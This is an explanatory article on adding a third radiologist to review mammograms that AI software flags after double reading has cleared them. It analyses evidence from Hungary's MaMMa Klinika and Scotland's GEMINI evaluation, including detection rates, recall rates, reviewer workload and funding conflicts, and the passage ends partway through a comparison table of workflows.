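# A third radiologist for mammograms that AI flags after two readers have cleared them

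## How two readers, an AI flag and a third radiologist fit together

Breast cancer screening uses routine X-rays to find cancers while they are small, in women who have no symptoms. The X-ray picture is called a mammogram, and usually there are two views of each breast. A trained reader, in most countries a radiologist, either clears the woman until her next screen or recalls her for further tests, such as an ultrasound or a biopsy. Few women screened have cancer. *Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* (Taylor-Phillips et al., 2018) followed one year of screening at 33 English centres, which found 7,055 cancers among 805,206 women, fewer than nine per 1,000.

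In many programmes, two people read every mammogram. Hospitals in several countries have added AI software trained on past mammograms to score how suspicious a new one looks. If the AI flags a mammogram that the two readers have cleared, a third radiologist looks again and decides whether to recall the woman. It is still unclear whether this finds more cancers early without adding too much work or too many false alarms, and whether the third radiologist is exercising real judgement.

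### Why two people read each mammogram

Even good readers overlook cancers on mammograms. *AI for interpreting screening mammograms* (Jiang, Gandomkar and colleagues, 2024) cites a study of 418,041 women in which radiologists reading alone had a sensitivity of 73%, meaning they detected cancer in 73% of the women who had it. Double reading, in which two radiologists or other trained readers each judge the same mammogram, had a sensitivity of 85% after the readers discussed their disagreements.

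The European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* suggest double reading for organised programmes. In the evidence that the European Commission (2019) gathered for this advice, sensitivity was 83% with two readers and 75% with one. Double reading also went with about a fifth fewer interval cancers, the cancers that doctors diagnose after a clear screen and before the next scheduled one. The accuracy studies date from the days of film, so the exact figures may not carry over to digital images. The NHS guidance on image reading, *Breast screening*, makes two readers mandatory in its programme. In the United States a single reader is normal, as the radiology news site AuntMinnie notes in *Should U.S. radiologists double read mammograms?*

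Two readers will sometimes disagree, so a programme needs a rule for whom to recall. The simplest is to recall every woman whom either reader wants to recall. In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, Coolen, Voogd and colleagues (2018) studied 99,013 mammograms from a Dutch region that used this rule. The second reader led to 612 more recalls and the detection of 82 more cancers. Cancers found rose from 6.2 to 7.0 per 1,000 women, and the share of women recalled rose from 3.0% to 3.6%.

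Most programmes are more sparing and use either arbitration, in which a further reader or pair of readers decides whether to recall, or a consensus discussion, in which readers meet to decide. Of the 33 English centres, 11 used a third reader and 22 a consensus process, according to AuntMinnie's *Does double reading improve breast cancer screening*. Only 12 centres hid the first reader's opinion from the second, so readings described as "independent" are often not fully independent.

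Arbitration substantially reduces the number of women recalled. In the English data, the first reader alone would have recalled 4.76% of women, and at least one of the two readers would have recalled 6.19%. After arbitration, 4.08% were recalled, fewer than the first reader alone would have recalled, and the second reader still added 627 cancers that the first had missed. But some 17,000 women whom at least one reader wanted to recall were not recalled, and arbitration can miss a cancer that one reader saw.

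### What "missed" means

Two readers can miss a cancer because it isn't visible on the mammogram, or because they overlook it or take it for something harmless. Jiang and colleagues tried to separate these cases in an Australian programme with double reading. Experienced radiologists reviewed the earlier mammograms of 729 women with cancer, all of which two radiologists had reported as normal. In 24.8% of cases, the panel judged that the cancer had been visible and that the programme should have acted on it. In the rest, the earlier images showed either signs too slight to act on or no sign at all.

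The team retrained two AI models on Australian cases, and the models recognised 83% and 80% of the cancers in the missed group. That is encouraging, but the panel knew that each woman had cancer, which makes a faint shadow easier to see. The retraining also used equal numbers of cancers and normal or benign cases, whereas in ordinary screening nearly all mammograms are normal and false flags accumulate.

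A screening clinic does not have this hindsight. There, a "missed" cancer is only a mammogram that the AI flagged after the human readers cleared it. Nobody yet knows whether the woman has cancer, and the great majority of women flagged this way do not.

### The design step by step

The order of events matters, because it fixes who knows what at the moment of each decision.

1. Two readers judge the mammogram. Neither sees any output from the AI.
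2. If they disagree, ordinary arbitration or a consensus discussion settles the matter. The result is the decision the woman would have received had there been no AI.
3. The AI reads the same images, usually at the same time as the humans, and gives them a score. A score above a set threshold, the operating point, produces an AI flag: the system's judgement that the mammogram is suspicious enough for recall.
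4. The software compares the AI's result with the human decision. If the humans have recalled the woman, the recall stands whatever the AI's score. If the humans have cleared her and there is no flag, she stays cleared. Only a mammogram that the humans cleared and the AI flagged goes further.
5. A radiologist, the additional reviewer, carries out the additional review. The AI's region of interest, the area it marks as suspicious, is now on the screen.
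6. The additional reviewer either recalls the woman or overrules the flag, and that decision is final.

In Aberdeen, De Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026) released the AI's output only after the routine decision, as they report in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*. This shows which cancers the additional review added, because routine reading had already cleared those mammograms. Some of the flagged mammograms had also been through arbitration, so the additional reviewer may be reopening a case that a colleague closed after the first two readers disagreed.

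In a variant used in the German study *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, mammograms with the AI's top risk score also went to the ordinary consensus meeting, where the radiologists could see the AI's result.

Other ways of using AI in screening change the first human reading or do away with part of it:

- AI can replace the second reader. Sharma, Ng and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading*, simulated this on 275,900 past mammograms and estimated a saving of 30% to 45% in human work, although arbitrations rose from 3.3% to 12.3% of cases.
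- AI can sort mammograms by risk and so decide which get one reader and which get two, as in Sweden's MASAI trial.
- AI can show its marks to radiologists during their first read, as at the 12 German sites in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*.

The additional review saves no work, because it keeps double reading unchanged and adds a check after it. As of July 2026, the European guidelines lean towards this cautious approach. They suggest double reading with AI support over double reading without it, and advise against replacing two readers with one reader and AI. Both recommendations are conditional and based on evidence of very low certainty, and neither specifies how the AI should support the readers.

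### The record of older computer-aided detection

Radiologists have used similar software before. From 1998, American clinics could buy computer-aided detection, which marked suspicious spots for a radiologist to consider while reading a mammogram. It spread quickly after Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, raised payments for its use in 2002, but the evidence came later and was poor.

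Taylor and Potts (2008), in *Two systematic reviews to compare effects of double reading and computer-aided detection*, pooled ten studies of single readers with and without computer-aided detection software. With the software, recalls rose by roughly a tenth, but cancer detection did not rise significantly. In an English trial by Gilbert and colleagues, 28,204 women's mammograms were read both by one reader with the software and by two readers without it. The review *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading* reports that both methods detected about 7 cancers per 1,000 women, but the recall rate was 3.9% for one reader with the software and 3.4% for two readers. The least favourable results come from a study of 43 American facilities by Joshua Fenton and colleagues, which NIH's *Computer-Aided Detection Reduces the Accuracy of Mammograms* (2007) summarises.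 Recalls were 32% higher with the software, and radiologists had to consider about 2,000 false marks for every true mark on a cancer.

The rise in recalls may be specific to that period. Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, compared 625,625 digital mammograms and found no increase in false alarms with the software. They also found no benefit, as radiologists detected 4.1 cancers per 1,000 with or without it. By 2012, radiologists were using it on 83% of the mammograms in the study's registries. The studies agree that the software did not improve detection, which is reason enough to judge newer systems by what happens to women in clinics rather than by laboratory scores.

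### The measures

The recall rate is the share of screened women who are called back. The cancer detection rate is the number of cancers found at screening per 1,000 women. Dividing the detection rate by the recall rate gives the positive predictive value (PPV) of recall, the share of recalled women who have cancer. In the English data, the recall rate was 4.08% and the detection rate was 8.8 per 1,000, so the PPV was about 21% and about four in five recalled women had a false alarm.

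A higher detection rate does not necessarily mean that women benefit. The cancers that only the second English reader found were smaller on average, and more of them were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells still confined to the milk ducts (30.5% against 22.0%). Some of these growths would never have harmed the woman. Better evidence of benefit would be fewer interval cancers and fewer or less advanced cancers at the next scheduled screen, but both take two or three years to count.

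### What follows from the design alone

If the first two readers work exactly as they would without the AI, the third radiologist can only add to the women whom routine reading recalls. Every woman the two readers recall is still recalled, whether she has cancer or the recall is a false alarm. Cancer detection and the recall rate can therefore only stay level or rise.

The extra recalls can raise or lower the overall PPV, which is the average of the PPVs for routine and extra recalls, weighted by the number of each. It rises only if the extra recalls contain a larger share of cancers than the routine ones do.

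The number of extra cancers is a product of four terms:

**extra cancers = women screened × rate of cancers missed but visible × share the AI flags × share the additional reviewer accepts**

Any one term can limit the benefit. If the first two readers miss few cancers, there is little left to find, and even a perfect AI adds nothing if the third radiologist overrules its correct flags. The second term is the hardest to measure, because a cancer that everyone misses shows up only later, if at all.

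### An illustrative example

The following numbers are invented, though they sit within the range of real programmes. Take 10,000 women. Routine double reading recalls 450 of them and finds 80 cancers, a PPV of 17.8%. Let 20 more women have a cancer that is visible on the mammogram and that the readers missed. That is 2 per 1,000, about what one gets by applying the Australian share of missed cancers to a detection rate of 8 per 1,000. The AI flags 80% of the 20, and the additional reviewer accepts half of those flags:

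10,000 × 0.002 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 8 extra cancers

Suppose the AI flags 1,000 of the mammograms that both readers cleared, and 16 of them show a cancer. The third radiologist recalls 8 of the 16 and, wrongly, 32 of the other 984. Each extra cancer detected therefore requires 125 additional reviews and 5 extra recalls, and the PPV of the extra recalls is 20%. Across the programme, detection rises by 10% and recalls by 9%, while the PPV rises only slightly, from 17.8% to 18.0%. The 1,000 additional reviews add 5% to the 20,000 ordinary readings.

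The Dutch second reader is a useful comparison because, without arbitration, that reader could also only add recalls. Each extra cancer the second reader found took about 1,200 readings and 7.5 recalls. By the example's figures, an additional review directed by AI is a much more efficient way to find one more cancer, even though it searches among cancers missed by two readers rather than one.

Lowering the AI's threshold for flagging a mammogram catches more cancers but also raises more false alarms. The table varies only this threshold. It assumes that the third radiologist recalls half of the flagged cancers and about 3% of the other flagged mammograms at every setting.

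| Per 10,000 women (illustrative) | High threshold | Middle threshold | Low threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additional reviews | 400 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Missed cancers among the flags | 12 | 16 | 18 |
| Extra cancers found | 6 | 8 | 9 |
| Extra recalls | 19 | 40 | 73 |
| Additional reviews per extra cancer | 67 | 125 | 222 |
| Extra recalls per extra cancer | 3.2 | 5 | 8.1 |
| PPV of the extra recalls | 32% | 20% | 12% |

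These averages understate the extra work needed to find each additional cancer at lower thresholds. Moving from the middle threshold to the low one finds one more cancer but adds 1,000 reviews and 33 recalls. The Aberdeen data show a similar pattern. At the threshold in live use, the AI flagged 1,345 cleared mammograms, which led to 55 recalls and 11 cancers. De Vries and colleagues calculated that a stricter threshold would have given 896 flags, 45 recalls and 10 cancers. Finding the eleventh cancer therefore took 449 reviews and 10 recalls, compared with an average of 122 reviews and 5 recalls per cancer at the live threshold. This is only one cancer, and another year might have gone differently. Still, a clinic choosing a threshold should consider the reviews and recalls needed to find the last cancer as well as the average.

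All this assumes that the first two readers do not change how they read, but they might. Coolen and colleagues caution that radiologists may read differently when no second reader follows them, and a further check after both readers could make them less careful. De Vries and colleagues suspect the opposite happened in Aberdeen, where knowing about the study may have made the routine readers more careful. In the example, the AI and the additional reviewer would find 40% (0.8 × 0.5) of any cancers the two readers newly missed, so the readers would have to miss about 13 of the 80 cancers they now find before the gain of 8 disappeared. That would be a large decline, but a clinic that counted only the cancers found at additional review would see that number rise and mistake the decline for success.

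The benefit of the extra review depends on the third radiologist's judgment as well as the AI's flags. A radiologist who recalled all 1,000 flagged women would find all 16 cancers but cause 984 false alarms. This would be an extreme case of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. Overruling every flag would take 1,000 reviews and find no cancers. The radiologist in the example recalls 40 of the 1,000 women and finds 8 cancers, whereas 40 women chosen at random from the same group would include fewer than one with cancer on average. But the radiologist also overrules 8 correct flags, so 8 women with cancer are told their result is clear.

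## Hungary: the first routine use, at MaMMa Klinika

The first real figures for the additional review come from Hungary. In 2021 MaMMa Klinika, a screening provider with several sites, began running an AI system called Mia on mammograms that two radiologists had already read. Kheiron Medical Technologies, a London company with Hungarian roots, developed Mia. The Irish Times' *Using AI to detect breast cancer that doctors miss* (2023) reports that this was the software's first use on patients. It also reports that Edit Karpati, a radiologist who worked for Kheiron and whose son had co-founded it, introduced the clinic's director to the company.

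Kheiron called the arrangement an "extra reader" in *Post-market real-world data demonstrating use of an AI system* (2022), which presented early results to a radiology congress. It is a low-risk way for a clinic to try AI for the first time because double reading stays in place. *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection* (Ng, Oberije and colleagues, 2023) gives the fullest account of the programme, covering four sites from April 2021 to January 2023.

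### Three phases

MaMMa Klinika invites women aged 45 to 65 every two years and also screens women who come on their own initiative. More than a quarter of the women in the study were over 65. The clinic followed the usual order of steps, and an arbitrator settled disagreements between the first two readers. Mia marked each mammogram "recall" or "no recall", except for just under 2% that it could not process.

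The first phase took place at one site and covered 3,746 screens. Mia flagged 396 mammograms that double reading had cleared. One senior radiologist reviewed all 396 and recalled six women, all of whom had cancer.

In the second phase, the clinic added three sites and two reviewers. All three reviewers independently read every flagged mammogram, and one of them then made the final decision after seeing all three opinions. The AI flagged 1,024 of 9,112 screens, which led to 22 recalls and 13 detected cancers. The clinic also used this phase to train the reviewers.

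During both pilots, the clinic gave women the result of double reading before the additional review took place, so an extra recall meant contacting a woman who had already been told she was clear. On 4 July 2022, the additional review became part of standard care, and the clinic began to wait for it before giving anyone their result. Each flagged mammogram now went to one of the three reviewers, who decided alone. By the end of January 2023, 1,186 flags among 15,953 screens had led to 48 recalls and the detection of 11 cancers.

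| | Phase 1: one site, one reviewer | Phase 2: four sites, three reviewers per case | Phase 3: live use, one of three reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screens | 3,746 | 9,112 | 15,953 |
| Cancers found by double reading | 48 | 126 | 238 |
| Flagged mammograms reviewed | 396 | 1,024 | 1,186 |
| Extra recalls | 6 | 22 | 48 |
| Extra cancers | 6 | 13 | 11 |
| Extra cancers per 1,000 screens | 1.6 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
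| Flagged mammograms per extra cancer | 66 | 79 | 108 |
| Extra recalls per extra cancer | 1.0 | 1.7 | 4.4 |
| Share of flags overruled | 98.5% | 97.9% | 96.0% |

The three columns cannot be added together because phase 2, which covers the first site from April to December 2021, includes every screen from phase 1. Ng and colleagues' totals of 24 extra cancers and 70 extra recalls therefore cover only phases 2 and 3, which together included 25,065 screens. Double reading found 364 cancers in those screens, so the additional review raised detection by 7%, from 14.5 to 15.5 per 1,000. The recall rate rose from 7.4% to 7.7%.

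In live use, the additional review took 108 readings and 4.4 recalls for each extra cancer it found, compared with about 134 readings and 5.2 recalls per cancer for the clinic's ordinary double reading. A flagged mammogram probably takes longer to judge than an ordinary one, though, because two radiologists have already seen nothing worth recalling in it. Phase 2 had 79 flagged cases per extra cancer, but three people read each case, so each extra cancer took about 236 readings.

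The AI's flags clearly directed the reviewers to mammograms that were more likely to show cancer. In phases 2 and 3 the flags covered about a tenth of the mammograms that double reading had cleared, and a random tenth would have contained about two of the 24 cancers. It is harder to say how much of the gain came from the AI and how much from the reviewers. The additional reviewers averaged about 25,000 mammograms a year, roughly twice as many as the clinic's other readers, and nobody tested what they would have found on a third reading without the AI's marks.

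### Why the yield fell in live use

Between phase 2 and live use, the number of extra cancers found per 1,000 screens halved. Before the launch, the clinic had set Mia to a stricter threshold because the reviewers could not handle as many cases, and the share of mammograms flagged fell from 11.2% to 7.4%. A stricter threshold would explain the lower total, but it should also have raised the number of cancers found per review, which fell instead.

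Ng and colleagues simulated the results with Mia set to an even stricter operating point, the same in every phase. Phase 2 would have found 11 extra cancers, or 1.2 per 1,000 screens, and live use would have found 10, or 0.6 per 1,000. The gap is nearly as wide as before, so the change of operating point explains little of it.

The change in how reviewers decided is a more likely explanation, at least for the false alarms. In phase 2 they recalled 2.1% of the flagged women, and 59% of those recalled had cancer. In live use they recalled 4.0%, and 23% had cancer. With three opinions, reviewers may have dismissed weak suspicions that one working alone would act on. But the radiologist in phase 1 also worked alone and raised no false alarms. Reviewers in the pilots may also have held back unless the signs were strong, because a recall meant reversing a result the woman had already received.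 This is speculation, but it fits the pattern of recalls.

None of this explains why reviewers found fewer cancers per 1,000 screens. There may have been fewer left to find, since the ordinary readers recalled more women in live use than in phase 2 (7.7% against 7.0%) and detected more cancers (14.9 per 1,000 against 13.8). The first site's share of screens also fell from 63% in phase 2 to 30% in live use, and the published results are not split by site. Some women recalled late in the study may still have been waiting for a diagnosis when data collection ended.

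Chance could also account for much of the difference. If the true rate had been the same in both phases, 24 cancers would still split at least this unevenly about one time in ten. A clinic planning to adopt the design should still expect the live figure of 0.7 per 1,000 rather than the pilot figures, because few clinics could assign three reviewers to every flag.

### A stricter threshold

The simulated operating point would have cut the work sharply. In live use, the reviewers would have seen 457 flagged mammograms instead of 1,186 and recalled 24 women instead of 48, and they would still have found 10 of the 11 cancers. That is about 46 reviews per extra cancer. The other 729 reviews and 24 recalls led to only one more cancer, which was more work than finding the last cancer took in Aberdeen.

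In phase 2, the stricter setting would have saved 750 reviews (2,250 readings, as three people read each case) and missed two of the 13 cancers. Across both phases, it would have found 21 of the 24. This looks like a good trade-off for a service short of radiologists, though the women whose cancers were missed could be worse off.

Ng and colleagues describe the simulation as precise. This is true for the software, because every mammogram that Mia flags at the stricter setting is also flagged at the looser one. It is less certain for the reviewers, whom the simulation assumes would have made the same decision on each case. Reviewers who see fewer flags, and know that these are the most suspicious ones, might spend longer on each and recall a larger share. Only live use at the stricter setting could test that assumption.

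### What the reviewers' decisions reveal

The reviewers overruled at least 96% of the AI's flags in every phase, so they did not simply defer to it. But any sensible reviewer would overrule most flags when most are false, so the high rate is little evidence that they picked the right women to recall.

The Irish Times describes Éva Ambrózay, a radiologist with more than two decades of experience, reviewing a mammogram that two colleagues had cleared. She studied the areas that the software had circled in red, decided that one of them was "something" and ordered a biopsy. She also showed the reporter an image of a 58-year-old woman with a tiny tumour that the AI had marked but that she found hard to see. In such a case the reviewer must decide how far to trust the AI's mark when she can barely see anything suspicious herself.

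Phase 2 offered a direct way to study this, because three experienced people independently judged the same 1,024 flagged mammograms. Frequent agreement about which women to pick out would suggest that their decisions rested on something visible in the images. If they mostly disagreed, a woman's recall in live use would depend heavily on which reviewer got her case. Ng and colleagues published no figures on agreement, and they list the effect of differences between readers as a question for later work.

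### Testing the claims

Brogan's press release from Imperial College London, *New AI tool detects up to 13% more breast cancers than humans*, has the most favourable result in its headline. The 13% comes from phase 1, where one reviewer at one site added six cancers to the 48 that double reading had found. The gain in live use was 5%. Brogan also gives the relative increase in recalls as 0.28%, but that is the increase in percentage points. The relative increase was 3.7%.

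The title of Kheiron's 2022 abstract claimed better detection "without unnecessary recalls". That was true of the same 3,746 screens, which the abstract covered, but six correct recalls out of six are compatible with a true rate of correct recalls as low as 61%. In live use, 37 of the 48 extra recalls were false alarms. That is still only one for every 431 women screened, which many programmes would accept.

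All three phases showed a statistically significant rise in detection. This is a weaker result than it sounds. Since an additional review can only add cancers, the comparison could go in one direction only. With the test used here, any phase with six extra cancers passes and any phase with five fails. (The paper prints the p-value for phase 1 as 0.0031, but six cancers against none gives 0.031.)

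**Sensitivity.** In live use, the programme found 249 of 253 known cancers, a sensitivity of 98.4%, up from 94.1% with double reading alone. These figures leave out interval cancers, which are diagnosed between scheduled screens. Ng and colleagues followed the women for only two to nine months, whereas the next screen was two years away, and they state that they had no information yet about interval cancers. They cite estimates from other programmes of 0.7 to 4.9 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened. At those rates, the 15,953 live screens would be followed by 11 to 78 interval cancers, and the sensitivity would drop to between 96% and 76%.

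The simulation shows a second problem with the figure. At the stricter operating point the programme finds 248 cancers instead of 249, yet its reported sensitivity rises to 98.8%. This happens because the number of known cancers falls from 253 to 251, when cancers the programme misses should stay in the count. The same thing happens in phase 2. The numbers would make sense if the count included only cancers that the double readers had recalled or the AI had flagged. In that case, the four known misses in live use and six more in phase 2 would be correct flags that reviewers overruled, compared with 24 correct flags that they accepted. This is a guess, because the paper does not explain where those ten cancers came from. Either way, the sensitivity figures should not be used to decide whether to adopt the design.

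Kheiron's marketing piece *Transforming cancer diagnostics with the power of AI* goes further, claiming that Mia "could halve the number of missed cancers". If "missed" includes every cancer that surfaces before the next screen, the 24 extra cancers would be half of the total only if at most 24 others surfaced in that time. That is just under 1 per 1,000 women, close to the bottom of the published range. The claim is easier to defend if "missed" means only cancers that were visible on the mammogram, but the study did not count those.

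**Kinds of cancer.** The paper reports that 83.3% of the extra cancers were invasive, meaning that they had grown beyond the milk ducts or glands where they began. That is 15 of the 18 cancers for which this information was available. It was missing for the other six, so the true share of all 24 lies between 63% and 88%. Of the 17 cancers whose size was known, eight measured 10 millimetres or less. These figures are encouraging because screening is meant to catch small invasive cancers, but the paper gives none for tumour grade or spread to the lymph nodes, which would better indicate how dangerous the cancers were.

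All four sites belonged to one institution and used X-ray equipment from one manufacturer. Double reading there found over 14 cancers per 1,000 screens, compared with fewer than nine in the English data. Ng and colleagues suggest that the rate may have been high because screening was catching up after the pandemic, and the many older women will also have contributed. Where cancer is more common, two readers will probably miss more of it, leaving more for a third to find. The software may also have been better suited to these mammograms than to those from other countries. The Irish Times reports that Kheiron trained it partly on mammograms from Hungarian clinics, though none of the study's own mammograms were used for training.

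**Funding and competing interests.** Kheiron funded the study and its staff analysed the data. Of the 11 authors, six were Kheiron employees with stock options, including Karpati and her son Peter Kecskemethy, the chief executive. A seventh sat on the company's advisory board and held options, and an eighth was a paid consultant. The other three, including Ambrózay, the radiologist in the newspaper report, worked for the clinic and declared no competing interests. The basic counts of flags, recalls and cancers leave little room for interpretation, and the paper openly discloses its short follow-up. The company's involvement is more of a concern for results that were not published, such as how often the reviewers agreed and what happened to the women whose flags they overruled.

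### The clinic and the software since 2023

The live programme was still running when the paper appeared in November 2023. The last women in the study were screened in January 2023 and were due again in January 2025, so the clinic should by now be able to count the interval cancers and next-round cancers for everyone in the study. Neither the clinic nor the company appears to have published these counts. There also seems to be no public account of whether MaMMa Klinika still does the additional review, or at which operating point.

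In October 2024 Kheiron became part of DeepHealth, the software arm of RadNet, an American chain of imaging centres. Radiology Business' *RadNet has spent over $54M on acquisitions so far in 2024* (2024) cites a regulatory filing that puts the price at $1 million. RadNet's finance chief declined to discuss it, and one commentator wondered whether the deal included other, undisclosed payments. RadNet paid $103 million for iCAD, another developer of breast AI, according to Stempniak, in *RadNet pays $33M to acquire cloud-based imaging solutions provider*. Kheiron's low price suggests that a prominent paper and working installations had not turned Mia into a valuable business, but it doesn't show how well the software detects cancer.

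The new owner promoted a different use of the software. Axente (2024), in *Deephealth Expands Its AI-Powered Cancer Diagnostic and Screening Portfolio*, presented Mia as a way to get the quality of double reading from a single human reader. The commercial appeal is obvious, because replacing a reader saves a clinic money, while an additional review takes time. Ng and colleagues had proposed combining the two uses, so that the labour saved by an AI second reader would offset the labour of the extra reviews. But the Hungarian results come from a clinic where two people had already read every mammogram, so they cannot show that one of those readers is unnecessary.

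DeepHealth seems to have stopped promoting Mia, though it does not appear to have said publicly that it withdrew the product. Its page about the acquisition describes Mia in the past tense and directs visitors to SmartMammo. Mia is also missing from a list of the company's breast products in Imaging Technology News (2025) and from the announcement in which DeepHealth (2026) introduced its newest cancer detection tool, Mammo Dx. The Hungarian clinic used version 2.0 of Mia, which was soon out of date. The Scottish evaluation used version 3, according to O'Shea (2026) in *AI mammography tool boosts detection, cuts workload*. A clinic that wants to copy the Hungarian programme today would probably need different software, and would have to measure again how many mammograms that software flags and how many of those flags its own reviewers accept.

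## Scotland: the GEMINI evaluation in Aberdeen

In Aberdeen, the additional review ran inside a public screening service and used a newer version of Mia. De Vries and colleagues evaluated it between 27 February and 5 October 2023 at NHS Grampian, which runs screening in north-east Scotland. The evaluation, GEMINI (Grampian's Evaluation of Mia in an Innovative National breast screening Initiative), covers 10,889 women, most of them aged 50 to 70, whom the programme invites every three years.

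Kheiron, the developer, had less control over the results than it had in Hungary. University and NHS researchers analysed the data in a secure workspace that Kheiron could not enter, and the company checked the results in a separate workspace. Kheiron still received the government grant, according to NHS Grampian's *GEMINI Participant Information Sheet* (2022), and its science lead is one of the nine authors.

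### What was live and what was simulated

The researchers studied two uses of the AI, Mia. The additional review was live, and women came back for tests because of it. The researchers only simulated the other use, in which Mia replaces the second reader for some mammograms. Two people read the mammograms as usual while Mia scored them in the background. The researchers later calculated what would have happened if the second reader had skipped every mammogram that both the first reader and Mia cleared.

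In the live part, two or three senior readers reviewed each flagged mammogram and reached a consensus. They came from a pool of five, each with at least five years' experience. Yellow outlines marked up to three regions of interest in each view. Under the evaluation plan that de Vries and colleagues published with the paper, the reviewers could also see the woman's earlier mammograms, her clinical notes and the result of any earlier arbitration.

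The reviewers were instructed to use a low threshold for recall, including women with subtle changes that might point to cancer as well as those with plainly suspicious findings. The threshold comes from the grades that NHS staff use when they review the last clear mammogram of a woman with an interval cancer to judge whether the readers should have acted. A clinician told each woman recalled this way that the AI had found an area that needed a closer look.

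Women could opt out, and 93 of the 17,421 who attended did. NHS Grampian told them in a leaflet that a human always makes the final decision, and that the staff did not expect the readers and the AI to disagree very often. But the expected rate of additional review in the evaluation plan was about one mammogram in ten, and the actual rate was one in eight.

### What the additional review found

Routine double reading recalled about 485 of the 10,889 women and found 106 cancers. The 1,345 mammograms Mia flagged made up 12.4% of those in the study. The 55 additional recalls that followed found 11 more cancers, raising detection from 9.7 to 10.7 per 1,000 women. The recall rate rose from 4.5% to 5.0%, a relative increase of 11.3%.

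One in five of the extra recalls led to a cancer diagnosis, close to the 21.9% for routine recalls. The other 44 women had a false alarm, or one for every 247 women screened. The gain of 1.0 cancer per 1,000 is higher than the 0.7 in Hungary's live phase, but with only 11 cancers, the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.8 per 1,000.

De Vries and colleagues put the extra workload at 6%, counting each review as a single reading. Two or three people judged every flagged case, so the service did about 12% to 18% more readings.

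The evaluation plan had forecast about 38 extra recalls (0.37% of women), but the reviewers made 55 (0.51%). Most of the excess came from the AI flagging more mammograms than expected. The share of flags that led to a recall was about what the plan implied.

Seven of the 11 extra cancers were invasive, six of them grade 2 and one grade 3, the most aggressive grade. The other four were ductal carcinoma in situ, three of them high grade. Seven of the 11 measured less than 15 millimetres. Invasive disease made up 64% of the extra cancers, compared with 78% of those found by routine reading, but with so few cases the difference could easily be due to chance.

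Four of the 11 cancers had already been through ordinary arbitration. In each case, one reader had wanted to recall the woman and the arbitrator had decided against it. Unless the AI marked a different spot from the one that worried that reader, a human had already seen what it flagged. The flag led more people to review the dismissed suspicion, this time with the suspicious area outlined. This benefited the four women, who would otherwise have received a clear result. The section on England discusses how arbitrators treat correct flags from an AI.

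### How long the reviewers took

A member of the study team timed the reviews with a stopwatch.

| Length of review | Flagged mammograms | Recalled | Cancers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 seconds | 848 (63.0%) | 7 (0.8%) | 3 |
| 30 to 60 seconds | 357 (26.5%) | 19 (5.3%) | 4 |
| 1 to 2 minutes | 114 (8.5%) | 19 (16.7%) | 2 |
| 2 to 5 minutes | 16 (1.2%) | 5 (31.3%) | 2 |
| Not recorded | 10 (0.7%) | 5 (50.0%) | 0 |

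The 1,335 timed reviews would have taken about 18 hours even if each had run to the top of its time band. With three people at each review, that is 54 hours of staff time, or about five hours per extra cancer. The added time is small, but the reviews come on top of everything the readers already do. De Vries and colleagues therefore cannot be literally right to conclude from the short times that the additional review does not increase overall reading time.

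The reviewers overruled 95.9% of the flags, nearly the same share as in Hungary, and this time the researchers recorded why. In 53.6% of these cases, the reviewers compared the mammogram with earlier ones and saw no notable change. In 30.2%, the marked area looked benign, and in 7.0% it was calcium in a blood vessel. Fewer cases involved scars from surgery or a spot that earlier tests had cleared.

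Mia analyses only the four current images, so it could not take into account that a shadow had been there three years before. More than half of the overruled flags were therefore dismissed because of information that only the reviewers had. Software that compared a mammogram with earlier ones might never raise many of these flags, which would save the reviewers a good deal of work. The reviewers saw no lesion at all in only 2.4% of dismissals, which suggests that they could usually see what the AI had marked and thought it harmless.

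It is harder to say whether half a minute is long enough. An experienced reader can recognise a calcified artery or an unchanged shadow within seconds, and the reviewers seem to have slowed down when they were unsure, as the share of women recalled rose steadily with the length of the review. Three of the seven women recalled within 30 seconds had cancer, so the quick recalls were not careless either. De Vries and colleagues see the speed as a sign that senior readers could assess the AI's opinion critically and override it.

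The same figures could also mean, more worryingly, that reviewers had got into the habit of dismissing the AI's flags. Readers at the Aberdeen centre typically spend 30 to 60 seconds on an ordinary mammogram and one to two minutes on an arbitration. Most additional reviews were shorter than an ordinary reading, even though the AI had flagged these mammograms as suspicious and the reviewers had to look at the outlines, compare earlier images and agree. They knew that colleagues had already cleared every one of these women. After several hundred false flags, a habit of dismissing them would produce much the same review times as expertise. The link between longer reviews and recall does not rule this out, because a decision to recall may take longer to discuss. An unchanged shadow is also not always harmless, since some cancers grow slowly.

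The evidence leans towards expertise. The reviewers found cancers at every speed, their recalls were about as accurate as routine ones, and in at least four cases they reversed a colleague's arbitration. But all of this evidence comes from the women they recalled, and nobody has reported what happened to the 1,290 they did not recall.

The University of Glasgow's *Pioneering study finds AI increases cancer detection by more than 10 percent* (2026) gives the share of cancers that double reading misses as about 20%. If that held in Aberdeen, the 106 cancers found would imply that roughly 26 were missed, of which the additional review caught 11. Some of the remaining 15 may have been invisible on the mammogram, and others may be among the women whose flags the reviewers dismissed. Counting later cancers among those 1,290 women, split by the length of the review, would help greatly in deciding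 between the two accounts. De Vries and colleagues plan to monitor interval cancers, and the last women in the study were due for their next screen in October 2026, so the data should soon exist.

### Combining the review with fewer readings

GEMINI's main proposal pairs the additional review with a saving elsewhere, as the Hungarian team had suggested. It works like this:

1. One person reads every mammogram, and so does the AI.
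2. If both clear the woman, she gets a clear result and no second person looks.
3. Otherwise a second person reads the mammogram, and arbitration follows if needed.
4. If the humans clear a woman whom the AI has flagged, the case goes to additional review.

The AI's threshold for a second reader in step 2 is lower than its threshold for additional review in step 4, so every mammogram that reaches additional review has already had two human readers, as in the live part. Additional review therefore finds the same 11 extra cancers.

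The researchers compared 17 workflows. The table shows five of them, with changes relative to routine double reading. It counts one reviewer per flag.

| Workflow | How tested | Cancers found | Recalls | Human readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additional review | Live | +10.4% | +11.3% | +6% |
| Additional review, stricter threshold | Simulated from live decisions | +9.4% | +9.3% | +4% |
| AI replaces the second reader when it and the first reader both clear | Simulated | No change | −12.2% | −37% |
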